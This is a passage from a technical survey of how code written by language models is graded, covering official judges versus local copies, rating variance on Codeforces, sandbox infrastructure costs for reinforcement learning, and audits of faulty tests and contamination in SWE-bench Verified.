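*ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on three sites, with 446 problems from Codeforces, 281 from Nowcoder and 63 from Luogu, all from the second half of 2024. Nowcoder and Luogu are mainly in Chinese. Nine models wrote eight programs per problem, for a total of up to 56,880 submissions. The team left out small models without special training in reasoning, partly to avoid sending the sites programs with little chance of passing. The best model, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved 20.9% of the problems with one program each.

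Yang and colleagues also recorded the first test each program failed. Early tests tend to check basic input handling, while later ones require efficient algorithms, so the position of the failure hints at its cause. The position also reveals more about the hidden data, up to 6.6 bits with 100 tests, but this did no harm in ProBench because the programs were independent samples.

Some researchers still use official judges. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) takes its verdicts from LeetCode, along with the share of tests passed where the site provides it. *A-ProS* (2026) has models revise rejected programs and submits the programs to Codeforces through an automated browser. The script needs timed waits, page reloads and two separate ways of reading the result, because scripts that rely on web pages designed for people break easily. For problems from ICPC contests, the researchers used an account rated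 at least 1,900, which can see details of the hidden tests.

### What the sites allow

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AetherCode*, object to this use of Codeforces because the site explicitly prohibits crawlers on its judging interface and its submission limits hinder experiments. Li and colleagues, who built InteractBench, likewise report that Codeforces prohibits automated submissions and imposes strict rate limits. Quan and colleagues, however, state that they strictly followed the site's terms. They restricted their method to academic use on past contests and withheld the bot's code until they had assessed the risks and asked Codeforces for permission. They advised other researchers to reproduce the method independently in the meantime.

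That makes their results hard to check, because an outsider has to write another bot and then rely on tests and machines that only Codeforces controls. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) add in *When Elo Lies* that limits on the site's API rule out large-scale reproduction, and that nobody can repeat the judging locally without the hidden tests.

The published rules on AI are mostly about fairness to human contestants. Under a rule posted by Codeforces' founder, MikeMirzayanov, contestants in rated rounds may use AI tools only to translate problem statements and for minor code completion. Outside contests, anyone may use AI for practice. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, from October 2025, prohibits all generative AI in the site's algorithm contests except for translating statements with a prescribed prompt. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, from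 August 2026, confirms that this ban still applies while the algorithm contests are running. These rules don't stop a researcher from testing a model on old problems, where the obstacles are the rate limits and the bans on bots.

Users' complaints suggest what the limits are, though sites can change them at any time. In the forum post *Codechef ide is tripping*, a learner on the site CodeChef reports having to wait 20 seconds between submissions, up from 5 seconds earlier that day. At that rate, one account would need 17 hours for a single model's share of CodeElo and 24 days for the whole study. With a daily cap of 250 submissions, the study would take more than a year. Sites can also restrict access to results. In December 2024, the user djm03178 could not open any submission page on Codeforces for about 20 minutes after trying several hacks, and complained that the site had never explained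 the restriction.

The sites have reason to be careful, because contestants share the judge with the bots. In November 2025, the Codeforces user ink65536 (2025) posted *New bot types on CF*, which listed accounts with random names that had each made 50 or 60 submissions within half an hour. According to the post, these bots seriously delayed the judging of ordinary users' code. The user suspected that someone was training an AI, but had no proof beyond the similar style of the programs.

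### Why ratings differ by 500 points

DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2,029 for its model R1, and later gave 1,530 for the same version. By the Elo formula, a participant with the higher rating should beat one with the lower rating about 95% of the time. Zheng and colleagues looked for causes by varying one part of the procedure at a time, with five models and eight contests:

| What changed | Largest difference | Where it occurred |
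|---|---|---|
| Order of failed and accepted programs | 394 points | Qwen3-235B, in one contest |
| Division of the contests | 1,122 points | DeepSeek v3.1, between divisions 2 and 4 |
| A repeat of the same run | 349 points | MiniMax-M2, averaged over eight contests |

The order of submissions matters because Codeforces deducts points for each failed attempt before the accepted one. A person's attempts have a natural order, but when a model writes nine independent programs, the evaluator decides which to submit first. Zheng and colleagues compared the best order, which puts an accepted program first, to the worst, which puts all the failures first. The average effect was much smaller than the maximum. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

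The division determines the problems and the human opponents. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2,070 in division 2 and 948 in division 4, which has the easiest problems. In CodeElo, by contrast, o1-mini did better in easier contests, with a rating of 1,906 in division 3 and 1,197 in contests that combined divisions 1 and 2. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the choice of contests by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

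Repeated runs differ because a model solves different problems each time. In one contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved a single problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points. Eight contests are too few to average out such jumps. With a standard deviation of 400 points per contest, the average over eight contests has a standard deviation of about 140 points, compared with 54 over CodeElo's 54 contests.

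These experiments show that ordinary differences in procedure are large enough to explain R1's drop, but they don't show which of them caused it. The same swings would occur even if the oracle judged every submission correctly. Evaluators can reduce them by keeping the contests and the order of submission the same, and by running each model several times.

### Local copies of the judge

Zheng and colleagues could run these experiments only because they had built their own judge. Language models wrote the test inputs, official solutions supplied the expected outputs, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checkers. The team discarded 111 problems whose solutions it could not verify and kept 260, with 13,691 tests. It acknowledges that some programs may pass these tests even though Codeforces would reject them.

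Reproducing a judge is easier with the official tests. *Beyond the Verdict* runs them on a server based on the open-source Universal Online Judge, with the same compiler settings as the original contests. OpenAI also had the complete tests for the Codeforces problems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It ran them locally under the official time and memory limits, and checked its setup by manually submitting solutions for the hardest problems to Codeforces. The paper reports a close match but gives no figures. OpenAI dropped one contest because it had an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade.

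The local judge let OpenAI test 1,162 programs from its model o3 on each of 102 problems. That makes 118,524 programs for one model, more than CodeElo's maximum for 33 models. Samples this large reveal abilities that eight attempts would usually miss. On one hard problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Eight programs chosen at random would all have failed 96% of the time, so a benchmark like CodeElo would normally have recorded that the model couldn't solve the problem.

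OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed, and used a ranking method to pick which ten to submit. This gave o3 a rating of 2,724, which is not directly comparable with CodeElo's ratings. OpenAI used contests that included the hardest problems, which CodeElo mostly avoided. OpenAI also assumed that o3 took as long as the median person who solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts, while CodeElo assumed every model answered within the first minute.

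The same paper shows how much a weaker model can gain from extra verdicts. An earlier system, o1-ioi, took part in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), whose organisers hosted a portal for its submissions. It generated 10,000 programs for each problem but could submit only 50 of them, and it scored 213 of 600 points. If it could have submitted all 10,000, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

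### InteractBench

The interactive problems that OpenAI avoided are the hardest to copy, because the judge needs a working interactor as well as test data. Li and colleagues built local judges for 322 of them: 220 from Codeforces, 61 from ICPC, 24 from the IOI and 17 from AtCoder. Where an official package was available, as for the IOI, they adapted it. For the others they used the following procedure:

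1. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, each draft a program that generates test data. GPT-5.2 selects one draft, which produces 100 fixed tests.
2. The same two models draft interactors from the problem statement.
3. The candidate judge runs 15 human-written programs that the official judge accepted and 30 wrong ones. Half of the wrong ones are human submissions that the official judge rejected. The other half are programs with small deliberate changes, such as a broken message format or too many questions.
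4. The candidate passes only if it gives the right verdict on all 45 programs. Otherwise the models receive a record of what went wrong and try again.
5. After three rounds, human experts repair whatever still fails.

Experts had to intervene on 31 problems. As a final check, Li and colleagues manually submitted five model-written programs per problem to the official judge, where the site's rules allowed, and compared the verdicts.

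The validation is thorough by the standards of the field, but it could miss errors on individual problems. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong programs would still reject all 30 in the validation set about 21% of the time. The real risk is higher because the models could revise a failing judge and retest it on the same 45 programs. Five official verdicts add little for any one problem, since a judge that is wrong about 10% of programs would match all five 59% of the time. The audit is more informative about the benchmark as a whole. If all the verdicts (up to 1,610) agreed, the average disagreement rate would probably be below 0.2%. Li and colleagues report verifying consistent outcomes but don't publish a disagreement rate.

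They then tested 16 model configurations with ten programs per problem. For 322 problems, that is 51,520 programs and, with 100 tests each, up to about 5 million test runs. The published pass rates are consistent with 298 problems, the number without the IOI, which would lower the total to 47,680 programs. Either total is far more than a site that bans bots would allow.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5, hard problems |
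|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 55.4% | 75.2% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.2% | 70.5% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 33.2% | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 31.2% | 6.0% |

The newest of these models date from late 2025. The two top-scoring models also drafted the generators and interactors, so a wrong program could pass if the same model misread the problem both when solving it and when drafting the test code. The validation with human programs makes this unlikely to explain a lead of more than 20 points, but an evaluator could rule it out by having other models write the judge.

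A local judge can also record every message between solver and interactor, which shows why a program failed. Of Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's failures, 62% were wrong answers, 12% broke the protocol, and 12% exceeded the question budget. In 40% of GPT-OSS-120B's failures, by contrast, the program hung. This often seems to have happened because the model mistook the task for an ordinary one and wrote a program that waited for input that never came.

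Because they controlled the judge, Li and colleagues could also measure how much the hidden information adds to the difficulty. When they gave the solver all the hidden data at the start on 150 problems, GPT-5.2's pass@1 rose from 51.1% to 76.7%. They also found that GPT-5.2 solved 70.5% of the problems with five independent attempts and 67.7% with five rounds of revision based on the judge's feedback. Revision mostly fixed compilation and protocol errors and rarely corrected a wrong idea.

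### How far to trust a copy

An official judge is the better source of ground truth, but it returns few verdicts and its owner can withdraw access. Evaluators can get as many verdicts from a local copy as their machines can handle, but those verdicts are only as reliable as the copy's validation.

Validation results can also overstate how accurate tests are. For AetherCode, Wang and colleagues collected more than 30,000 human solutions to 456 problems. Their automatically generated tests rejected 89.9% of the wrong ones. They then hired 67 experienced contestants to write tests against the wrong solutions that still passed, until the tests classified the whole collection correctly. Because the contestants wrote their tests to catch those particular solutions, the perfect score does not measure how often the tests would accept a new wrong program. A second team of ICPC gold medallists added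 missing cases and wrote more wrong and slow solutions to find errors outside the collection.

An evaluator can get a fairer estimate by manually submitting a small random sample of new programs to the official judge. If the copy disagrees with the official judge on 1% of programs, the formula for random tests gives a 95% chance that 300 submissions will include at least one disagreement. That is about a tenth of the number of submissions CodeElo needed for one model. To look for false acceptances, the evaluator should sample from programs that the copy accepted. Most wrong programs fail on both judges, so a sample full of them would show close agreement even if the copy missed every subtle error.

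## Engineering measurements: what verdicts cost at high volume

The time and computing resources a local judge needs to reach a verdict depend on what it has to run. Checking a contest program takes little more than a compiler and the program's tests. Checking a change to a large software project requires the whole project and the right version of every library it uses, and setting these up can take longer than running the tests.

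### The parts of one verdict

An oracle for such changes works through five stages:

1. The request waits in a queue until the cluster, the group of machines that runs the sandboxes, can accept it.
2. A machine fetches the image, a packaged file system that contains the project and its libraries, unless it already has a copy.
3. The machine starts a sandbox from the image.
4. The oracle applies the model's change and runs the tests.
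5. The oracle deletes the sandbox, which frees memory and processors for the next request.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, timed several of these stages in a service that Amazon uses to train models on programming tasks. With images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. The machines were not assigned at random, but the gap remained when the team compared only sandboxes with the same image. In a separate test, security rules that block unwanted network traffic raised the median from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

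Queueing can take longer than both. When the team requested 1,000 sandboxes and limited the cluster to creating ten per second, the median wait in the queue was 50 seconds. Creation itself then took at most 8 seconds for 99% of the sandboxes.

Test times vary with the project. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports times for a smaller system running 128 sandboxes at once. On average, preparing an ordinary sandbox took 89 seconds and computing the reward, which includes running the tests, took 15 seconds. Some test suites need far longer, and Amazon's service allows them 30 minutes.

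Cleaning up a sandbox doesn't delay the verdict, but one left running occupies a machine. In one stress test, Amazon's training program cancelled requests for sandboxes that the cluster still fulfilled. At the peak, at least 4,181 more sandboxes were running than the program had slots for. The service now tracks every request until it finishes, even if the caller has cancelled it, and deletes or reuses any sandbox that arrives late.

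### Why training needs so many verdicts

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks, then adjusts it to make the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. Every attempt needs a verdict from the oracle on whether it succeeded. Testing a model once on SWE-bench Verified takes 500 verdicts, while a training run takes thousands.

A common training method gives the model several tries at the same task, eight in Amazon's runs, and compares each result with the group's average. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the group, even though the oracle has checked each one. On a task that the model solves once in 20 tries, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time.

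Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Amazon's service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. The model works in one sandbox, and the training program then copies its change into a clean one for grading, so that nothing else the model altered can affect the tests. Some attempts needed two grading sandboxes. About 1.9 million sandboxes were used for grading, more than 18 times CodeElo's maximum number of submissions. At one submission every 20 seconds, the limit a CodeChef user reported, 1.9 million submissions would take 14 months.

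DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, works on a larger scale. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a unit of about 160 machines that creates some 3 million sandboxes a day and has run more than 380,000 at once. These figures include both the sandboxes where models work and those used for grading. According to the company's report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), training requires millions of sandboxes at once, which DeepSeek spreads over several such units.

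### How many machines

A simple rule, known in queueing theory as Little's law, gives the capacity an oracle needs:

*sandboxes in use = arrivals per second × seconds each sandbox is held.*

If 20 requests arrive per second and each holds a sandbox for 60 seconds, 1,200 sandboxes are in use on average. Amazon's standard sandbox reserves two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory. One of its machine types has enough processors for 46 of these sandboxes but enough memory for only 21, so 1,200 sandboxes need 58 machines. At the list price of $4.75 per machine-hour, a verdict costs about 0.4 cents.

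Each extra second per verdict occupies 20 more sandboxes, or about one more machine. If every request also had to fetch its image, which takes about 13 seconds, the oracle would need 70 machines instead of 58.

The rule gives an average, but requests often come in bursts. DeepSeek's 3 million sandboxes a day is about 35 per second, and its containers, the most common kind of sandbox, last a median of 17.4 minutes. If every sandbox lasted that long, about 36,000 would be in use at once, less than a tenth of the recorded peak. Some last more than three hours, which raises the average, and a single job can request 32,000 at once.

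Most of the reserved capacity sits idle. In a sample of 198 Amazon sandboxes, programs used 10.5% of the processor time and 1.9% of the memory set aside for them. DeepSeek therefore allocates its sandboxes more capacity than its machines have, and fits up to 3,200 containers on one machine. But sandboxes can then slow each other down. Huang and colleagues found that neighbouring work slowed time-sensitive tasks by 45.2%, and that scheduling rules reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. A slowdown of that size could cause false rejections. Amazon avoids the problem by reserving each sandbox's full share, which leaves the unused capacity idle.

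### Smaller images

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI showed how much time and storage better images can save. SWE-bench, the larger benchmark that SWE-bench Verified is drawn from, has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, and each task needs the project as it stood just before a particular fix. An image consists of layers, each recording changes to the files below it, and a machine stores a shared layer only once. The original images shared too little. In the image for one task from the web framework Django, the top layer took 330 MB, of which 291 MB was the project's full history. Django supplies 850 of the tasks, and each task's image had its own copy of that history.

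Epoch AI moved the history into a lower layer shared by many Django images, which cut that top layer to 40 MB. It did the same with software required by the plotting library matplotlib, which cut one of matplotlib's top layers from 1,900 MB to 110 MB. The total size of the images for SWE-bench Verified fell from 189 GiB to 30 GiB.

With these images, Epoch AI ran all 500 tasks in 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 processor cores. Because many tasks ran in parallel, this averages about eight seconds per task, including the time the models spent writing their changes. Another team had reported more than ten minutes per task on one machine, though probably a weaker one. To match Epoch AI's times, an evaluator also needs enough access to the model to use 100 to 150 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, in just over an hour.

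Ready-made images also make verdicts more repeatable. Without them, each evaluator builds the images from instructions that often don't fix the version of every library, so an image built today may differ from one built last year.

DeepSeek has too many container images for any one machine to store. In one week its sandboxes used more than 130 TB of them, and the typical image served only three sandboxes within a job. Huang and colleagues found that programs in sampled images read only 4% to 13% of the data, so DSec starts a sandbox immediately and fetches each part of its image when a program reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as with every image stored locally. Fetching whole images first took more than an hour.

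Amazon decided against this method because it requires extra software on every machine. Stored copies of images also worked well, because each of its training runs used only 24 to 88 images and, in one group of runs, about 80% of repeat requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous request.

### Lighter sandboxes

SWE-MiniSandbox, by Yuan and colleagues, does not use containers or container images. It stores each task's Python libraries in a compressed archive, unpacks them into a private folder, and uses Linux features to hide the rest of the machine from programs in that folder. Average preparation time fell from 89 to 24 seconds, and models trained this way did about as well as models trained with containers.

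With 256 sandboxes on one machine, the method's unpacking overloaded the disk and processors. Preparation took 116 seconds, almost as long as the 124 seconds with containers, and complete attempts took 551 seconds, against 431 with containers. Spreading the same load over two machines cut preparation to 21 seconds. Yuan and colleagues also report using 89 GB for SWE-bench Verified, where ordinary images take 605 GB, but Epoch AI's improved images take only 30 GiB, so containers can achieve much of that saving too. The method's isolation is also weaker, and Yuan and colleagues advise against using it for untrusted code, which is a serious restriction for an oracle with hidden tests.

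The lighter sandbox, SWE-MiniSandbox, also gave slightly different verdicts from the official containers when Yuan and colleagues judged the same changes with both. It accepted every change that the official containers accepted, plus 7 more from the weaker model and 11 more from the stronger one. Yuan and colleagues trace all the extra acceptances to tasks they could not set up properly, where they had dropped some tests or counted failures as passes. By the official standard, 7 of the 74 changes accepted from the weaker model were false acceptances.

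*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared four common ways to run model-written code: a single container, a sandbox rented from a hosting company, containers managed by the cluster software Kubernetes, and full virtual machines. The tests ran identical commands in each, without a model or grading. The time to start and run a trivial command varied by a factor of up to 110. When the job included downloading a project, changing it and running tests, the gap between the rented sandbox and the virtual machine shrank to a factor of 1.9.

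An attempt of 150 commands took 23.4 seconds with the fastest option and 42.5 seconds with the slowest, a difference of about 5,300 hours of machine time over a million attempts. Daytona employees wrote the comparison. The company sells sandboxes, and rented sandboxes started fastest, so the ranking deserves some caution. With any supplier, saving ten milliseconds on each command would save 417 hours over the same million attempts.

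### When the control software is the bottleneck

A cluster can respond slowly even when it has idle processors, because every request passes through the software that manages the cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, which arose while training a model at the company Prime Intellect. The oracle for programming problems ran up to 15 tests on each program and used more than 4,000 sandboxes at once.

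In the usual design, each command for a sandbox goes to the Kubernetes control server, which checks the sender's identity and records the request in a central database that takes writes one at a time. With thousands of sandboxes, Senghaas and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds per command, although the commands should have taken milliseconds. An oracle that sent each of 15 tests as a separate command would spend 37 seconds waiting for the control software.

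Their solution still uses Kubernetes to create sandboxes, but commands no longer pass through it. A separate gateway program looks up the sandbox's network address and sends the command directly to a helper process beside the sandbox, which runs the command inside it. The helper also signals when its sandbox is ready, so the training program no longer has to check the control server repeatedly. New sandboxes are ready in under ten seconds, whatever the load on the cluster.

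The INTELLECT-3 report doesn't give the new time per command. Amazon's service also sends commands directly, though, and Yan and colleagues measured its median time for a command that does nothing at 2.0 milliseconds. Two open-source alternatives took 14.3 and 203.5 milliseconds.

Creating sandboxes still depends on the control software. In one group of Amazon's runs, requests averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 in a single second when two runs started together. Such bursts can overwhelm the programs that approve new sandboxes or assign their network addresses. Amazon's service therefore limits how many sandboxes it creates per second and spreads them over many machines. In a trial with 1,000 sandboxes, the default placement put as many as 65 on one machine, and 254 sandboxes failed to get a network address at the first attempt. With at most three per machine, none failed. The team ran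 each arrangement only once, so other changes on the cluster may have contributed to the difference.

With these controls, the service delivered 10,000 sandboxes that 16 programs requested at once, half within 116 seconds and all within 308. An open-source manager called agent-sandbox delivered only 1,124 with its default settings. After Yan and colleagues added similar controls, it delivered all 10,000 in 547 seconds. In repeated runs with other settings, the two systems' total times overlapped, and the researchers acknowledge that they spent more effort tuning their own system.

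Before Amazon had all these controls in place, only 69.5% of attempts to start a session in its largest group of runs obtained a sandbox. Twelve of the 39 runs had trouble with the control software, and their retries lowered the figure. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts succeeded.

An oracle must not score such failures as wrong answers. If it gives an attempt zero because the sandbox crashed, it has falsely rejected a program it never tested. Both Senghaas et al. and Du et al. exclude these attempts from training. An evaluator who publishes a score should retry them rather than leave them out, because large or slow tasks may crash more often, and dropping them would change which tasks the score covers.

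### What grading adds to training

Yan and colleagues also measured how much grading slows training. In three of Amazon's four groups of runs, the part of the system that updates the model spent 65% to 78% of its time waiting for finished attempts. For 3,734 updates, the team identified the attempt that ended each wait and recorded what had been holding it up. These are the shares of total training time:

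| Arrangement | Obtaining a grading sandbox | Running tests |
|---|---|---|
| One test suite, new sandbox each time | 4.5–6.0% | 8% |
| Up to two test suites, new sandbox each time | 6.8% | 38% |
| One test suite, sandboxes kept ready | 1–2% | 8–10% |
| One test suite, at most 32 reusable sandboxes | 13.3% | 8% |

Creating the model's sandboxes took at most 0.9% of the waiting time. Most of the remaining waiting time went to other parts of the attempt, such as the model's own work. Removing a delay may speed up training by less than the table shows, because training may then have to wait for another attempt.

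Sandboxes cost little compared with the graphics processors (GPUs) that run and train the model. At list prices, a GPU costs about $20 an hour, while a sandbox costs 10 or 20 cents an hour, depending on whether one divides the machine's price by processors or by memory. Amazon's runs used 3.3 to 3.75 sandbox-hours for every GPU-hour. Allowing for repeated tests and evaluation, Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as GPUs. Spending more on sandboxes is therefore worthwhile if it keeps the GPUs noticeably busier.

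### The price of keeping sandboxes ready

Starting sandboxes before anyone requests them costs more but shortens waits. Yan and colleagues tested this in three pairs of training runs that differed only in the supply of grading sandboxes. With a stock of ready sandboxes, the typical wait fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, and 93% to 96% of gradings found one available. But total reserved processor time rose to 2.46 times its former level, because each ready sandbox only fits the task whose image it contains and the stock has to cover many tasks. If the same ratio applied to the cost estimate above, sandboxes would cost roughly 4% to 10% as much as the GPUs.

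The benefit for training is unclear. Runs with ready sandboxes reached the 24th update 9.4% sooner. But in two of the three pairs, most of the lead came from a first update that was about 400 seconds faster, far more than the shorter waits can explain. After the first update, runs with ready sandboxes were on average 8.7 seconds faster per update, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds faster to 21.0 seconds slower. Amazon creates sandboxes on demand by default.

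Discarding unused sandboxes sooner may save resources. When the team replayed recorded requests with a limit of 5 minutes instead of 35, idle time halved and at least 94.5% of requests still found a ready sandbox. But keeping too small a stock is worse than keeping none. With at most 32 grading sandboxes and a new one added about every three seconds, half of the gradings had to wait for a sandbox, typically for 39 seconds, which is why this arrangement has the highest figure in the table for obtaining a sandbox.

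### Verdicts that change with the conditions

An oracle should give the same program the same verdict every time, but the machine it runs on can change it. Yan and colleagues tested this with the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified, the human-written fixes that define a correct solution. They graded each patch twice under each of 16 combinations of eight conditions, including processor limits, memory, network access and time zone.

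Fifteen patches passed or failed depending on the conditions. Eleven of them failed when the sandbox had no internet access, and four were sensitive to processor limits. Another two received different verdicts under identical conditions, and two failed every time. Since the patches are correct by definition, every failure is a false rejection. In SWE-Gym, a larger collection of training tasks, 115 of 2,401 patches (4.8%) passed or failed depending on the conditions.

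An oracle's sandbox should block the internet, but some projects' tests only work with a connection. The evaluator can either include what those tests need in the sandbox image or drop the task.

Amazon's service now checks each task before training starts. The reference patch must pass twice, and an empty patch must fail twice. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, so checking 500 tasks costs less than $15 at list prices. It also found two Django tasks whose official tests accepted an empty patch. It can't catch every problem, because a model's patch may depend on conditions that the reference patch doesn't.

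The machine's resources also affect how well the model performs while it works on the task. Gian Segato studied this in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources, which is often more than the gap between leading models. ZenML's summary of the study, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), lists six setups and distinguishes two effects. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevent crashes unrelated to the model's ability. Beyond that, they help models solve tasks they could not solve before, perhaps by letting them install a large library or try a wasteful method.

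Extra memory can make the score more accurate by preventing crashes, but it can also make the task easier by helping the model. An evaluator therefore can't correct for infrastructure just by giving every model as much memory as possible, and has to publish the limits along with the score. Terminal-Bench adopted Segato's method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that didn't affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. An earlier revision, which Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May, changed 28 tasks. Pass rates rose most on tasks that had failed because outside software had changed, the resources were wrong or the instructions were faulty.

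Chance produces differences of similar size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't correct for a memory limit that is too low, because the same tasks fail in every run.

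### Cheaper verdicts and the errors they add

Running fewer tests saves time but lets more wrong programs through. If tests are chosen at random, a program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 46% chance of passing 15 tests, the maximum INTELLECT-3 uses, and a less than 1% chance of passing 100. For a short contest program, the extra 85 tests may take only a few seconds, less than creating a sandbox, so cutting tests is a poor way to save time unless the tests are slow.

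Stopping at the first failure, as Kattis does by default, is safer, because the remaining tests can't change the verdict when a program has to pass them all. Suppose an oracle has 100 tests, 80% of submissions are wrong, and a wrong program has a 30% chance of failing each test. Wrong programs then run 3.3 tests on average and correct ones run all 100, so the average submission runs 23. But stopping early means the oracle doesn't record how many tests a program would pass, which some training methods use as a partial reward. It also makes a faulty test harder to notice, because a program that fails only that test looks the same in the records as one that would have failed fifty.

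Reusing a sandbox saves the time needed to create a new one, but files or processes left behind by one program can affect the next. Yan and colleagues tested this by grading real patches and deliberately leaving behind changes that could alter the result. When they restored only the project's files between gradings, 64 of 787 verdicts were wrong. When they also checked and restored installed libraries, system settings and running processes, none were. The experiment included only 86 tasks, so errors could still affect up to 3.4% of tasks.

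The full check takes less than a second. Compared with keeping a stock of ready sandboxes and using each one once, reuse reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29%. In replays of recorded requests, however, it increased total sandbox time by 2% to 60%, because reusable sandboxes sat idle between gradings. Creating sandboxes on demand used the least sandbox time. Reuse makes more sense for contest problems, where a program may run for a fraction of a second and a four-second sandbox start would take up most of the total time. DeepSeek runs such programs in containers that it creates in advance and reuses. It cleans them after each program but doesn't guarantee that nothing remains, so an oracle with hidden tests would need a stricter check.

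Storing verdicts avoids running the same program twice. Models often produce the same change more than once, especially with eight attempts at each task. Yan and colleagues found only 72,496 distinct patches among 211,625 attempts, so stored verdicts might have avoided up to two thirds of the gradings. A verdict can be reused only if the patch, tests, image and resource limits are all identical, since a change in any of these can change the result.

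An oracle that stores its verdicts also stores its mistakes. Suppose an unreliable test rejects a correct patch 5% of the time, and the model submits that patch 100 times. An oracle that runs the tests every time rejects about five of the submissions. An oracle that stores its first verdict usually rejects none, but it has a 5% chance of rejecting all 100. The average error rate is the same, but if the oracle stores a false rejection, the model learns that a correct solution never works. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having the oracle store a rejection only after two independent failures, which lowers the chance of storing a false one on the first submission from 5% to 0.25%.

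## Audits: wrong verdicts in published benchmarks

Grading a program twice can expose a test that gives inconsistent verdicts, but not one that is wrong in the same way every time. Strengthening the oracle by adding tests may not help either, because if an existing test requires something the task never mentioned, that requirement remains. To find such errors, people or AI agents have to audit the benchmark by reading the task, the tests and the failed attempts, and deciding whether each program deserved its verdict.

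### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that a project's developers have already resolved. The oracle grades the model's patch with hidden tests from that project, and the patch has to pass them all. Some of these tests failed on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they should show whether the patch resolves the issue. Others passed both before and after the fix, so they should show whether the patch breaks anything else.

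SWE-bench's tests can reject valid fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, with three engineers per task. OpenAI then selected 500 of these tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were caused by the models. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every task defect they reported.

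The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the sample, the tests were too narrow and required code to match details of the developers' own solution. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% of the sample had other faults.

One example of a narrow test comes from an issue about pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The task is to make pyreverse read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests crash before they check anything.

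A task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that are too wide. Its description covers one issue, in which a function for solving xⁿ = a mod p misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers fixed this along with two other issues, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model struggled with them, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. The sample was also unlikely to reveal tests that accept wrong patches, because such tests make a task look easy.

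### Evidence that models had seen the fixes

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 was given the developers' fix and had 15 turns to get each model to reproduce it. A judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each model could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only the ID of one Django task, Gemini produced the changed code with the right line numbers.

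These examples show that contamination happened, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks it affected or by how much it raised scores. Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, argues that public data doesn't make such benchmarks invalid, because scores start near 0%, which would not happen if models had memorised the answers. Low starting scores are good evidence about the first models tested, but weaker evidence about models trained after the benchmark became popular.

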